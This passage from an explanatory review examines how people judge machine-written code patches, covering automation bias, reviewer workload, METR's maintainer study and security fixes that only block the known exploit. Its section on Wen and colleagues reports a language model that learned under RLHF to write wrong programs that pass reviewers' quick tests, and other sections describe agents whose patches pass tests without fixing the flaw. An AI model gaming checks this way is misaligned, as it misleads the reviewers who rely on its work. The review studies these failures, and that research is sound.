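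Of the 152 patches that a majority of developers judged wrong, DiffTGen exposed 27 (18%) and Randoop 31 (20%). They found mostly different ones, so together they exposed 51 (34%). The paper's conclusion that the tests caught "fewer than a fifth" of the wrong patches roughly fits each tool alone, but not the two combined. Even with the correct program as a guide, the generated tests missed about two thirds of the wrong patches.

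However, the tests raised no false alarms by the majority's standard, since the developers had also judged all 51 patches incorrect. The tests also settled four cases, one that the tool builders had wrongly labeled correct and three that they had labeled unknown. One of the three adds the condition `1 - nVars < -1` in front of a line in a statistics routine. The patch's effect is hard to tell from reading the code, but a test only has to compare the outputs.

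The developers spent about as long on the patches that the tests exposed as on the others. If that time reflects difficulty, errors that are easy for a test generator to find are not especially easy for people, so generated tests and human review can each catch some errors that the other misses. Both depended on the official fix here, which limits their use in ordinary review.

### How experts read code

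Eye tracking, which records where the eye rests (fixations) and its jumps between those spots (saccades), could show whether experienced reviewers look in better places. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports one consistent difference: novices tend to read code from top to bottom, while experts jump between regions as they follow the program's logic and revise their ideas about it. The experts' approach should help with a patch like the stopwatch one, where the problem is in another method.

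Findings about the number and length of fixations are less consistent. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes a study of 207 people in which novices had more fixations and looked at the code for longer than experts, and their pupils widened more, a sign of greater mental effort. *From Tokens to Structure* cites other work in which experts had more fixations, as well as studies in which people's eye movements differed but their accuracy did not. Someone who reads code more like an expert therefore may not find more errors.

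A recent experiment had suitable participants for testing whether experience helps, but it did not test this. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry, as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Every file contained planted faults, such as wrong variables and faulty checks, and some files carried false labels saying that a language model had written part of the code. The researchers were studying how the labels affected attention, so they did not count how many faults each person found, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

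Khojah and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. That could mean that careful reading exposes errors, or that people keep looking at a line once they suspect it.

### Knowledge of security and of the codebase

Programmers who caught incorrect assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment usually did so by working through an example that failed. Years of general programming may not help a reviewer think of the right example, but more specific knowledge can. For example, a reviewer who has seen attacks on file paths would be more likely to think of `/srv/out-private/keys`, the path that gets past the invented folder check.

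The experiments on security patches do not show how much such knowledge helps. In the 2024 study, everyone had the same training before the review, so there was no untrained group. The 2026 comparison of students and professionals used only patches in which the researchers had found no faults. Professionals are also not necessarily security specialists. Only one of the 32 practitioners in Khojah and colleagues' experiment was a security engineer.

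Researchers have avoided testing whether knowing the codebase helps people spot a wrong patch. Tao and colleagues excluded people who knew the buggy programs because they could not have separated the effect of the patch from that of prior knowledge. They point out that developers often have to work on unfamiliar code. But this choice also excluded the people who normally decide whether a project accepts a patch.

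Several of the study's participants thought that knowledge of the program mattered. One preferred to fix the bug by hand "with a deeper understanding of the program", and another, who had a low-quality patch, wrote that some context would have helped. The history of Rhino bug 76683 supports this view. The developer who had added the loop knew what it was for, so they would have had good reason to reject a patch that emptied it. A programmer with 20 years of Java but no knowledge of Rhino would first have to find the old bug report to learn the loop's purpose.

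Developers also forget a codebase over time. Le and colleagues considered asking the original developers to judge the patches, but some of the official fixes dated from as early as 2006, so the developers would have been hard to reach and might have forgotten the details.

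## Time pressure, review load and automation bias

A reviewer who knows a program well can still approve a wrong patch if they don't use that knowledge. The reviewer may be in a hurry, have a long queue of other patches, or trust the tool that wrote this one. Researchers studied these causes in aviation and medicine long before coding agents existed.

### How automation bias works

As background to an experiment with pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) links automation bias to blind trust in the tool, citing a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. The bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion without evaluating it, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it.

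A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a patch because the agent described it as fixing the bug. An error of omission occurs if an AI reviewer comments on a variable name and an unused import, and the human reviewer deals with both comments but never looks for a missing check that the AI overlooked.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. In the survey, 54% said that AI review comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. One interviewee said that some AI comments seem sensible but are wrong, and that people follow them and introduce new problems.

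People may also check a tool less once it has usually been right, which is partly reasonable. Suppose a thorough check takes 20 minutes and never misses an error. If one patch in five is wrong, a reviewer spends an average of 100 minutes for each wrong patch caught. If one in 100 is wrong, that average rises to more than 33 hours. Checking less becomes a bias when people cut back more than the tool's reliability and the harm from an error justify.

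Relaxed checking can also cancel much of the benefit of a better tool. Suppose the share of wrong patches falls from 20% to 10%, but the reviewer now approves 80% of the wrong ones instead of 50%. Out of 1,000 patches, the number of wrong patches approved falls only from 100 to 80.

The evidence that this happens in code review is mixed. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues used to review less rigorously when the author usually wrote working code, but now felt that every pull request needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers approved more and commented less over time, though a rising approval rate would be appropriate if the agents' patches were improving. In the paper's own GitHub data, the share of agent changes merged without recorded human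 review fell.

Researchers do not agree on when automation bias is strongest. According to Rosbach and colleagues, most studies link it to doing several tasks at once, but it also occurs when people do only one, perhaps because the tool's output is hard to verify. That would apply to many patches. In theory, time pressure should increase reliance on a tool by leaving people less capacity to think for themselves, but experiments have found both increases and decreases.

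### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) varied time pressure in an experiment where 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells. The estimate matters because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. The 2026 paper analyses the data further.

Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The predictions came from a working image-recognition model, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of the 25% threshold.

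The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. Without the countdown, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But in 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right without it followed wrong advice and moved to the wrong side of the threshold. In 29 cases, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right side.

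The 7% is not comparable to a false acceptance rate, because the 560 judgments include all the cases in which the AI was right. Only cases in which the AI was wrong and the expert was initially right could produce a reversal due to wrong advice. If the AI had been wrong on five of the 20 images, for example, there would have been at most 140 such cases, and the experts would have switched to the wrong answer in at least 27% of them. However, the experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, especially on images close to the threshold.

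Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases in each condition. With so few cases, the true rate under the countdown could be anywhere from about half to nearly double the rate without it. The errors in these cases averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, but they did not test this difference in error size. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.19, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

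There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when they were hurried. If *I* is an expert's initial estimate, *A* the AI's prediction and *F* the expert's final estimate, the researchers measure reliance as

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *I*| + |*F* − *A*|)

This measure is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if the expert adopts its prediction. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). At these averages, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would give a final estimate of 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it. The countdown would therefore add only about one percentage point, and the estimate would cross the threshold even without it.

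This measure also counts a move away from the AI's prediction as reliance, so less consistent estimates under the countdown could have raised it. A regression that accounts for direction gave a similar result, with the weight on the AI's prediction rising from 0.41 to 0.48.

Experts with more experience relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-level experience scale, from under 5 years to over 15. But this measure combines good and bad advice, so the result does not show that experience helped experts tell them apart. Overall, the experts moved towards the AI's predictions even when those were poor, though less than when they were good.

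The experiment shows that specialists can change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong suggestion, and this probably applies to code reviewers too. The 7% rate does not carry over to code review. A pathologist can move halfway towards the AI's estimate, whereas a reviewer usually has to approve a patch or not. The pathologists had also judged each image before they saw the advice. Reviewers rarely work out their own fix before reading a patch, so they usually have no earlier answer to compare it with and may rely on it more. However, they can run the code and ask the author questions. The time pressure also differs, because the pathologists were stopped after ten seconds and a reviewer with a long queue of patches has no such cutoff.

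### Programs that pass a quick check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, examined how time limits could combine with the way developers train language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. If the raters miss certain errors, the model can earn high ratings despite making them.

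For programming, the researchers did not have enough human ratings to train on. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward matched human judgments almost as well as people's judgments matched each other.

They then sampled 250 programming problems and had ten students with Python experience judge programs that the model had written before and after this training. The students had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments. They did not know which version of the model had written each program.

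After the model's training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but the share of correct programs barely rose. On problems where both versions of the model were wrong, the false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Nine of the ten students made more errors overall on the trained model's programs (p = 0.049).

The students spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they did not put in less effort. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students had to depend more on their tests.

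In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of them but often failed the first test a student tried. The training had much the same effect as GenProg's search because both kept whatever passed a small set of tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for fully correct programs, it solved more problems and its wrong programs misled people far less often.

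This result comes from a model with 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also argue that much of the effect may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic. When they fixed the bugs in the experiment on answering questions about long texts, they did not find the original effect. They did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat the human judgments, but they found that the training code had cut off the end of about 30% of the programming problems.

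The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The bugs matter less for its findings about reviewers, because they don't change the fact that students who had ten minutes and could run tests approved nearly half of the wrong programs.

The study does not show whether more time would have helped, because every student had the same limit. They used more than nine of the ten minutes on average, so some probably ran out of time. The 2024 debugging experiment also used a single limit of about 30 minutes per bug. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, people who caught an incorrect assertion had spent longer on it, but they may have spent longer because they had already noticed something odd.

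None of these experiments varied how long people had to judge machine-generated patches, so the idea that time pressure makes reviewers approve more wrong patches is an inference. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since a hurried reviewer might approve a patch to clear the queue or reject anything that is hard to check. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning reviewers different time limits for the same correct and wrong patches, then measuring the rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

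### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues provide the most detailed account of how reviewers experience the growing workload. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had a heavy review load, and analysed survey responses from 2,590 others at the same company in July and August 2026. Each respondent saw only some of the questions. The last two columns cover people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding and leave out those who reported no change.

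| Experience during review | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |

Among respondents, 56% agreed that code review drained them more than before, and 24% disagreed. Similarly, 53% agreed that they had less patience and focus, and 19% disagreed. Interviewees attributed the pressure to the number of pull requests, not wanting to hold up colleagues, and managers who expected AI to make everything faster. One said of pull request authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

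AI review tools did not clearly relieve the pressure. Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality and speed of their reviews, but those who used it for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who did not. This may be because people with more to review are more likely to try such tools.

These answers show how people feel about their reviews, but not how many errors they miss. Only about 9% of the people contacted responded, and those who find review stressful may have been more willing to answer. The comparisons also rely on memory. For subtly incorrect code, reviewers can report only the errors that they or someone else eventually noticed, so a person who approves every wrong patch and never hears about the consequences would report none.

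One interviewee described an AI-written patch that fixed the reported problem but introduced a fault that would have affected how almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this side effect only after merging the patch, but the interviewee did not attribute the oversight to haste.

Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to help analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then developed a theory of how its parts affect each other. They propose that a heavier load makes reviews shallower, both directly and by reducing reviewers' motivation. They also propose that clean, conventional-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, while suspicion of AI makes them read more closely. Agarwal and colleagues present these as claims for others to test, since the posts record what developers believe about review and don't measure how accurately they review.

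Reviewers also describe standards that should protect them from automation bias. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that their willingness to review an AI-written pull request depended on factors such as a limited scope, a clear reason for the change, and evidence beyond the project's automated tests. A survey cannot show whether reviewers keep to these standards when many pull requests are waiting.

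### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to examine what reviewers did as their workload grew. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told developers to use AI to double their productivity, measured as merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months.

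Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests increased 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
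| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The median number of reviews with comments stayed at about three a month per reviewer, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Most of the additional pull requests therefore received either an approval without a comment or no human review.

A reviewer who approves a patch without comment may have read it closely and had nothing to add because it was correct. Some of the decline in human review was deliberate, because the company began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review. Automation bias might also have contributed, but its effect is indistinguishable in the records from that of this policy or a shortage of time.

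Reviewers also did not seem to approve changes the company had labeled as AI-written with little scrutiny. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for their size. After the target took effect, pull requests with the AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviewers may have examined them more carefully, or the changes may have been harder to understand.

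The company's measures of quality did not worsen. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-labeled change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some harm.

Both measures could miss many wrong patches. When output grows quickly, the share of changes that undo earlier work can fall even as their number rises. The researchers estimate that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied these changes per developer by 1.4 and all pull requests by 1.8. Bug fixes had grown by a factor of 2.6, but the records do not show whether they repaired old faults or new ones. The two-week comparison also misses faults that take longer to surface or that someone other than the author repairs.

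## Maintainers reviewing agent patches that passed the tests

A project's own maintainers are probably the most likely to catch a wrong patch, because they know the code and have to maintain whatever they merge, but most experiments have not included them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers for a study it published in March 2026. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. All three projects are part of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, so METR could use patches that agents had already written for it.

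The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them. The per-model counts add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests, and the other 31 appear to be failed patches from a separate check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the official fixes, which were written by people and had already been merged by the projects. The patches were small, and the official fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

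METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. They worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issues were open. For each patch, they accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason if they requested changes, and rated how close the patch was to something they could merge. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests and that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

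Hiding the authorship matters because reviewers treat code differently when they know an AI wrote it. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed its automated checks if they got no further explanation of it. When the change only added tests, 79.5% were willing to accept it from a person and 61.5% from an AI. The gap was largest for refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. METR could not hide the authorship completely, since a maintainer might remember an official fix or recognise the style of a language model. Either would probably make the agents look worse by comparison.

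### How many patches they would have merged

METR measured the share of tasks on which each model's patch passed the tests and the share on which a maintainer would also have merged it. The merge score was 34.9 percentage points lower on average. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their projects had merged all of them. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's merge score by 0.68, so a raw score of 34% became 50%. It left the test scores unchanged because all the human patches pass the tests. The adjustment reduced the average gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

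These two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all the patches, or about 40% of those that passed. The agent percentages in this table are estimates calculated this way from METR's averages.

| | Agent patches that passed the tests | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Number reviewed | 265 | 47 |
| Maintainer would merge | about 40% | 68% |
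| Maintainer rated it about 80% finished or better | nearly 60% | about 85% |

METR says that roughly half of test-passing patches were unmergeable after the adjustment, though the averages suggest slightly less, a little over 40%. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the share at half to two-thirds, depending on the model. That range matches the rates before the adjustment.

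The last row of the table helps separate serious objections from fussy ones. The maintainers considered most of the human patches they refused to be nearly finished, so many of those refusals were probably about details. They judged around 40% of the agent patches to be less than nearly finished, compared with about 15% of the human ones. Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that refusals over code quality most likely reflect the maintainers' subjectivity. That may be true, but the same four people applied the same tastes to the human patches and accepted far more of them.

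### What the adjustment assumes

Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good patches that the maintainers refused. It does not correct for bad patches that they accepted. Let *t* be the share of test-passing agent patches that deserve merging, and *f* the rate at which maintainers accept patches that don't. If maintainers accept deserving agent patches as often as they accepted the human ones, the share they accept is

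0.68*t* + *f*(1 − *t*)

The division gives the right value of *t* only if the maintainers accepted no undeserving patches (*f* = 0). In that case, an observed rate of about 40% makes *t* about 58%. If they accepted 10% of the undeserving patches, *t* would be about 51%. Any false acceptance would mean the agents did worse than the adjusted figure suggests.

The 68% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that interval, the adjusted share of test-passing patches that maintainers refused would range from about 26% to 50%.

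Maintainers may also have been right to refuse some of the human patches. Project standards change, and a maintainer may now object to code that a colleague accepted years ago. The 32% refusal rate therefore combines inconsistency, disagreement between maintainers and changes in project standards.

The gap between the test score and the adjusted merge score also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could be due to an unusually strict reviewer or unusually weak tests, and these results don't distinguish between the two.

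METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. In a separate check of 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, it found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This supports the assumption, but METR did not choose the patches at random, and with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged overly strict tests in a larger share of tasks, though such tests do not always reject the patch being tested. Wrongly rejecting valid patches affects the models' overall scores but not the share of test-passing patches that the maintainers refused.

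### Why they refused patches

Maintainers of live projects often don't record why they rejected a patch. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed most of the pull requests they marked as AI slop without comment or review. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR had to choose among three main reasons for rejection, two of which concern incorrect patches.

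The most serious was a core functionality failure, meaning the patch did not resolve the issue or contained a bug. The Django patch that left a password unconverted would belong in this group.

The second reason was damage to other code. Suppose a patch saves memory by making a shared Python function return its results one at a time instead of as a list. The feature that prompted the change works, but another feature that computes the length of the result crashes. If the tests never run that second feature with real data, the patch passes.

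The third was code quality, such as poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. A forum reader of METR's report complained that one of the refusals it printed was about a comment in the code. Other objections to quality have more substance. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a task that asks for a new C++ function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to handle every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used it only for the first line of a longer warning, as in this shortened version:

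```cpp
// what the maintainer required
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the warning\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// what the model wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the warning\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so the model's patch is correct in the sense used here. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second line will still go to the screen. A maintainer therefore has good reason to refuse this patch, and the refusal is not evidence of whether maintainers can find bugs.

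METR charted how often maintainers rejected patches for each reason but did not print the percentages. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR said "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. In the forum thread *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (2026), started by mustaphah, the commenter kqr read the chart as showing that about a quarter of the test-passing patches did not solve the problem. Ritter noted that patches were rarely rejected for damaging other code.

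If kqr's reading is about right, the maintainers considered about 65 of the 265 patches wrong, or about 25%. That is somewhat more than the 15% to 20% estimated from strengthened tests for the same benchmark. The maintainers may have found errors that those tests miss, or called some correct patches broken. The agents and tasks also differ, and an estimate made by eye from a chart is too rough for a finer comparison.

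Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, more patches that would previously have failed the tests passed with only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

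These counts probably understate the number of wrong patches, because they record only one main reason for each rejection. A maintainer who quickly sees that a patch ignores the project's conventions can reject it without checking its logic. If that patch also has a hidden bug, the chart would still count it under code quality.

### Errors the maintainers may have missed

The students in Zhang and colleagues' debugging study failed to recognise most of the wrong patches, whereas METR's maintainers refused about 60% of the agents' work even though they knew it had passed the tests. Showing people a passing test suite therefore does not always lead to overacceptance. Reviewers can be hard to satisfy when they know the code, are paid for their time and see no label showing where a patch came from.

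However, the 60% covers correct and wrong patches together, so it is not a false acceptance rate. Nobody independently checked the roughly 105 agent patches that the maintainers accepted. Suppose 53 of the 265 patches (20%) were wrong. If the maintainers accepted 5% of those, about 3 of the 105 accepted patches would be wrong. If they accepted wrong patches as often as correct ones, about 21 would be wrong. METR's merge rates would be the same in both cases.

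The maintainers' reasons for refusing patches give a little evidence about whether they accepted too many. If they correctly identified several dozen functional failures, they can't have been approving patches regardless of whether the code worked. But we can't tell from the errors they caught how many they missed, and nobody checked whether the refusals were correct either.

Someone with METR's records could fairly easily make the first estimate of how often maintainers accept wrong patches to their own projects when they don't know who wrote them. They could run Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests on the accepted patches and inspect the failures by hand, though the faults in those tests would affect the result.

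### How the reviews differed from ordinary work

The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the service that automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each proposed change, because METR could not keep it running on such old versions of the code. It would normally catch many formatting faults before a maintainer looked at the patch, so some of the refusals over quality might not have happened. Without it, the maintainers may also have missed functional errors that the projects' other checks would have revealed. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents because missing tests are a common reason to send a patch back.

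Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments. A human contributor whose patch needs changes usually revises and resubmits it, so METR does not treat the rejections as proof that the models could not have produced acceptable patches. It thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

More rounds of review would not necessarily remove the bugs, though. If a maintainer objects only to the style of a wrong patch, the agent can fix the style but leave the error, removing what made the maintainer suspicious. The experiment stopped after the first decision, so its refusal rate may overstate how well a full review keeps such errors out.

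The maintainers also saw several patches for the same issue, in separate rounds. METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient over the rounds (p = 0.67). But a reviewer who has already seen other solutions knows more about the problem, and may notice an omission that would be hard to see from a single pull request.

The decisions also had no consequences, since no contributor was waiting for an answer, no release depended on the fix, and refusing a patch did not create more work. The developers in Newman and colleagues' study described the opposite conditions. METR's results are closer to what maintainers can do when they have time and an incentive to be thorough than to what they do on a busy day.

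METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) compared passing the tests with a broader judgment of whether a patch was ready to merge. The reviewers were METR's own staff, and the study covered one model and 18 tasks. Those tasks were much larger, with official changes averaging more than 500 lines, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how refusal rates changed over time.

### Newer models

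The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* page, which lists studies of this kind, showed no repeat with later models.

The study included too few models, five, to show whether agents were becoming better at producing mergeable patches. METR estimated that adjusted merge scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 and the difference became much smaller when it left out GPT-5. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and argued that merge rates had not improved since early 2025. It predicted each model's merge rate from those of the others, and a constant rate gave more accurate predictions than a steady rise. The squared errors were 0.0100 and 0.0129, or typical misses of about 10 and 11 percentage points. With five models, a difference that small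 is not evidence that progress stopped.

The closest later work is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks and set out in advance what a patch must do before they would merge it. A patch scores zero if it fails any blocking requirement, such as correct behaviour or staying within the scope of the task. Failing other criteria, such as readability, only lowers the score. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the benchmark's release in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all the tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

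Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading behind those scores combines hidden tests with the maintainers' written criteria. The scores are not merge rates, and no maintainer reviewed the patches. FrontierCode can therefore show that newer models still fall short of what maintainers ask for, but not whether a maintainer would notice what was wrong with a patch.

Some maintainers report better patches. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he recalls early fixes that covered up symptoms without addressing the underlying bug, but writes that over the past year fixes have come to land "in the right ballpark". This is one person's experience with one project. If it is typical, maintainers now receive fewer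 wrong patches, but those that remain look more like correct ones and may be harder to catch.

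## Security patches that stop the known exploit and leave the flaw

Fixes that cover up a symptom, like the early AI contributions to SwiftTerm that de Icaza recalls, are especially risky when the bug is a vulnerability. People who report a vulnerability often attach a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The usual check on a patch is to rerun that input. If the program no longer crashes or runs the attacker's code, the patch looks finished.

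Confirming that a patch stops the known exploit tests only one input and one route to the flaw, and attackers can look for others. An incomplete patch can even help them by showing which part of the code was weak. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that a growing share of security fixes later turn out to be incomplete or open to bypass. Meanwhile, the project may have closed the report and stopped investigating.

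### Blocking an input without removing the cause

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an example from Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications. Text from users could reach an evaluator, a component that runs expressions as small programs, and an attacker could use this to run code on the server. Two language models often responded by escaping certain characters in the text, so that the evaluator would no longer treat them as instructions. This sketch uses invented names:

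```java
// what both models often did: clean the text, keep the evaluator
String cleaned = escapeSomeCharacters(userText);
fullEvaluator.run(makeExpression(cleaned));

// correct fix: replace the evaluator with a restricted one
restrictedEvaluator.run(makeExpression(userText));
```

The models' change escapes a list of characters in user input, which stops the attack in the proof of concept. It also resembles good practice, since programmers routinely escape user input. But the dangerous component still receives text from users, and the patch fails if its list omits a character that an attacker could use. To approve it safely, a reviewer would have to establish that no other text can get through, which is much harder than confirming that the proof of concept no longer works. The restricted evaluator largely removes that problem because it limits what any text can do.

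1Password calls patches of this kind fragile. More than a third of the patches that its graders counted as resolving a vulnerability were fragile. 1Password says only that other inputs could reach the unsafe code, so some of these patches may be correct.

A flaw can also begin far from where the program crashes. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in mruby, a small version of Ruby that compiles programs into bytecode and runs them on a virtual machine. When a method call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. In one kind of assignment, it used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. Because the count was 15, the virtual machine treated the first argument as an array and read memory it should not have.

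The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. A coding agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first argument is an array. This stops the reported crash, but other routines in the virtual machine read their arguments the same way and have no such check, so a similar assignment still reads the wrong memory. If the first argument happens to be an array, the new check passes and the program silently uses the wrong arguments.

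Crash reports can lead to patches in the wrong place, because they list the functions that were running when the program failed. They omit code that had already finished, such as a compiler, even if it contains the flaw. Shen, Li and colleagues examined 92 tasks in which the official fix lay outside the listed functions. In 64% of them, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, changed a listed function and its patch still passed the exploit check. Some of those patches may be correct, since a program can have more than one good place for a fix.

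### The FLAWED study

The Spring AI patches come from a study that 1Password, the maker of a password manager, published on 6 August 2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, whose acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain faults, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six vulnerabilities. The other five were in Chrome, the Linux kernel, the message broker ActiveMQ, the mail server Exim and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI.

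The researchers chose serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each official fix also had to touch several files, functions or code paths. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Hoodlet said they wanted flaws serious enough for defenders to fix quickly, perhaps with a language model.

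Each model worked in three modes. It wrote a patch in one go, revised it with the help of a validator, or explored freely. The researchers combined each mode with nine prompts, which differed in style and in how complete and correct their information was, and collected 20 patches for each combination. That gives 540 patches for each pair of model and vulnerability, or 6,480 in all. They excluded 400 because the agent appeared to have looked up the official fix.

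Language models also graded the patches. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model also graded it, and the researchers averaged the results.

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Resolved the vulnerability, with no erroneous change in behaviour | 26.0% |
| Resolved the vulnerability, but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

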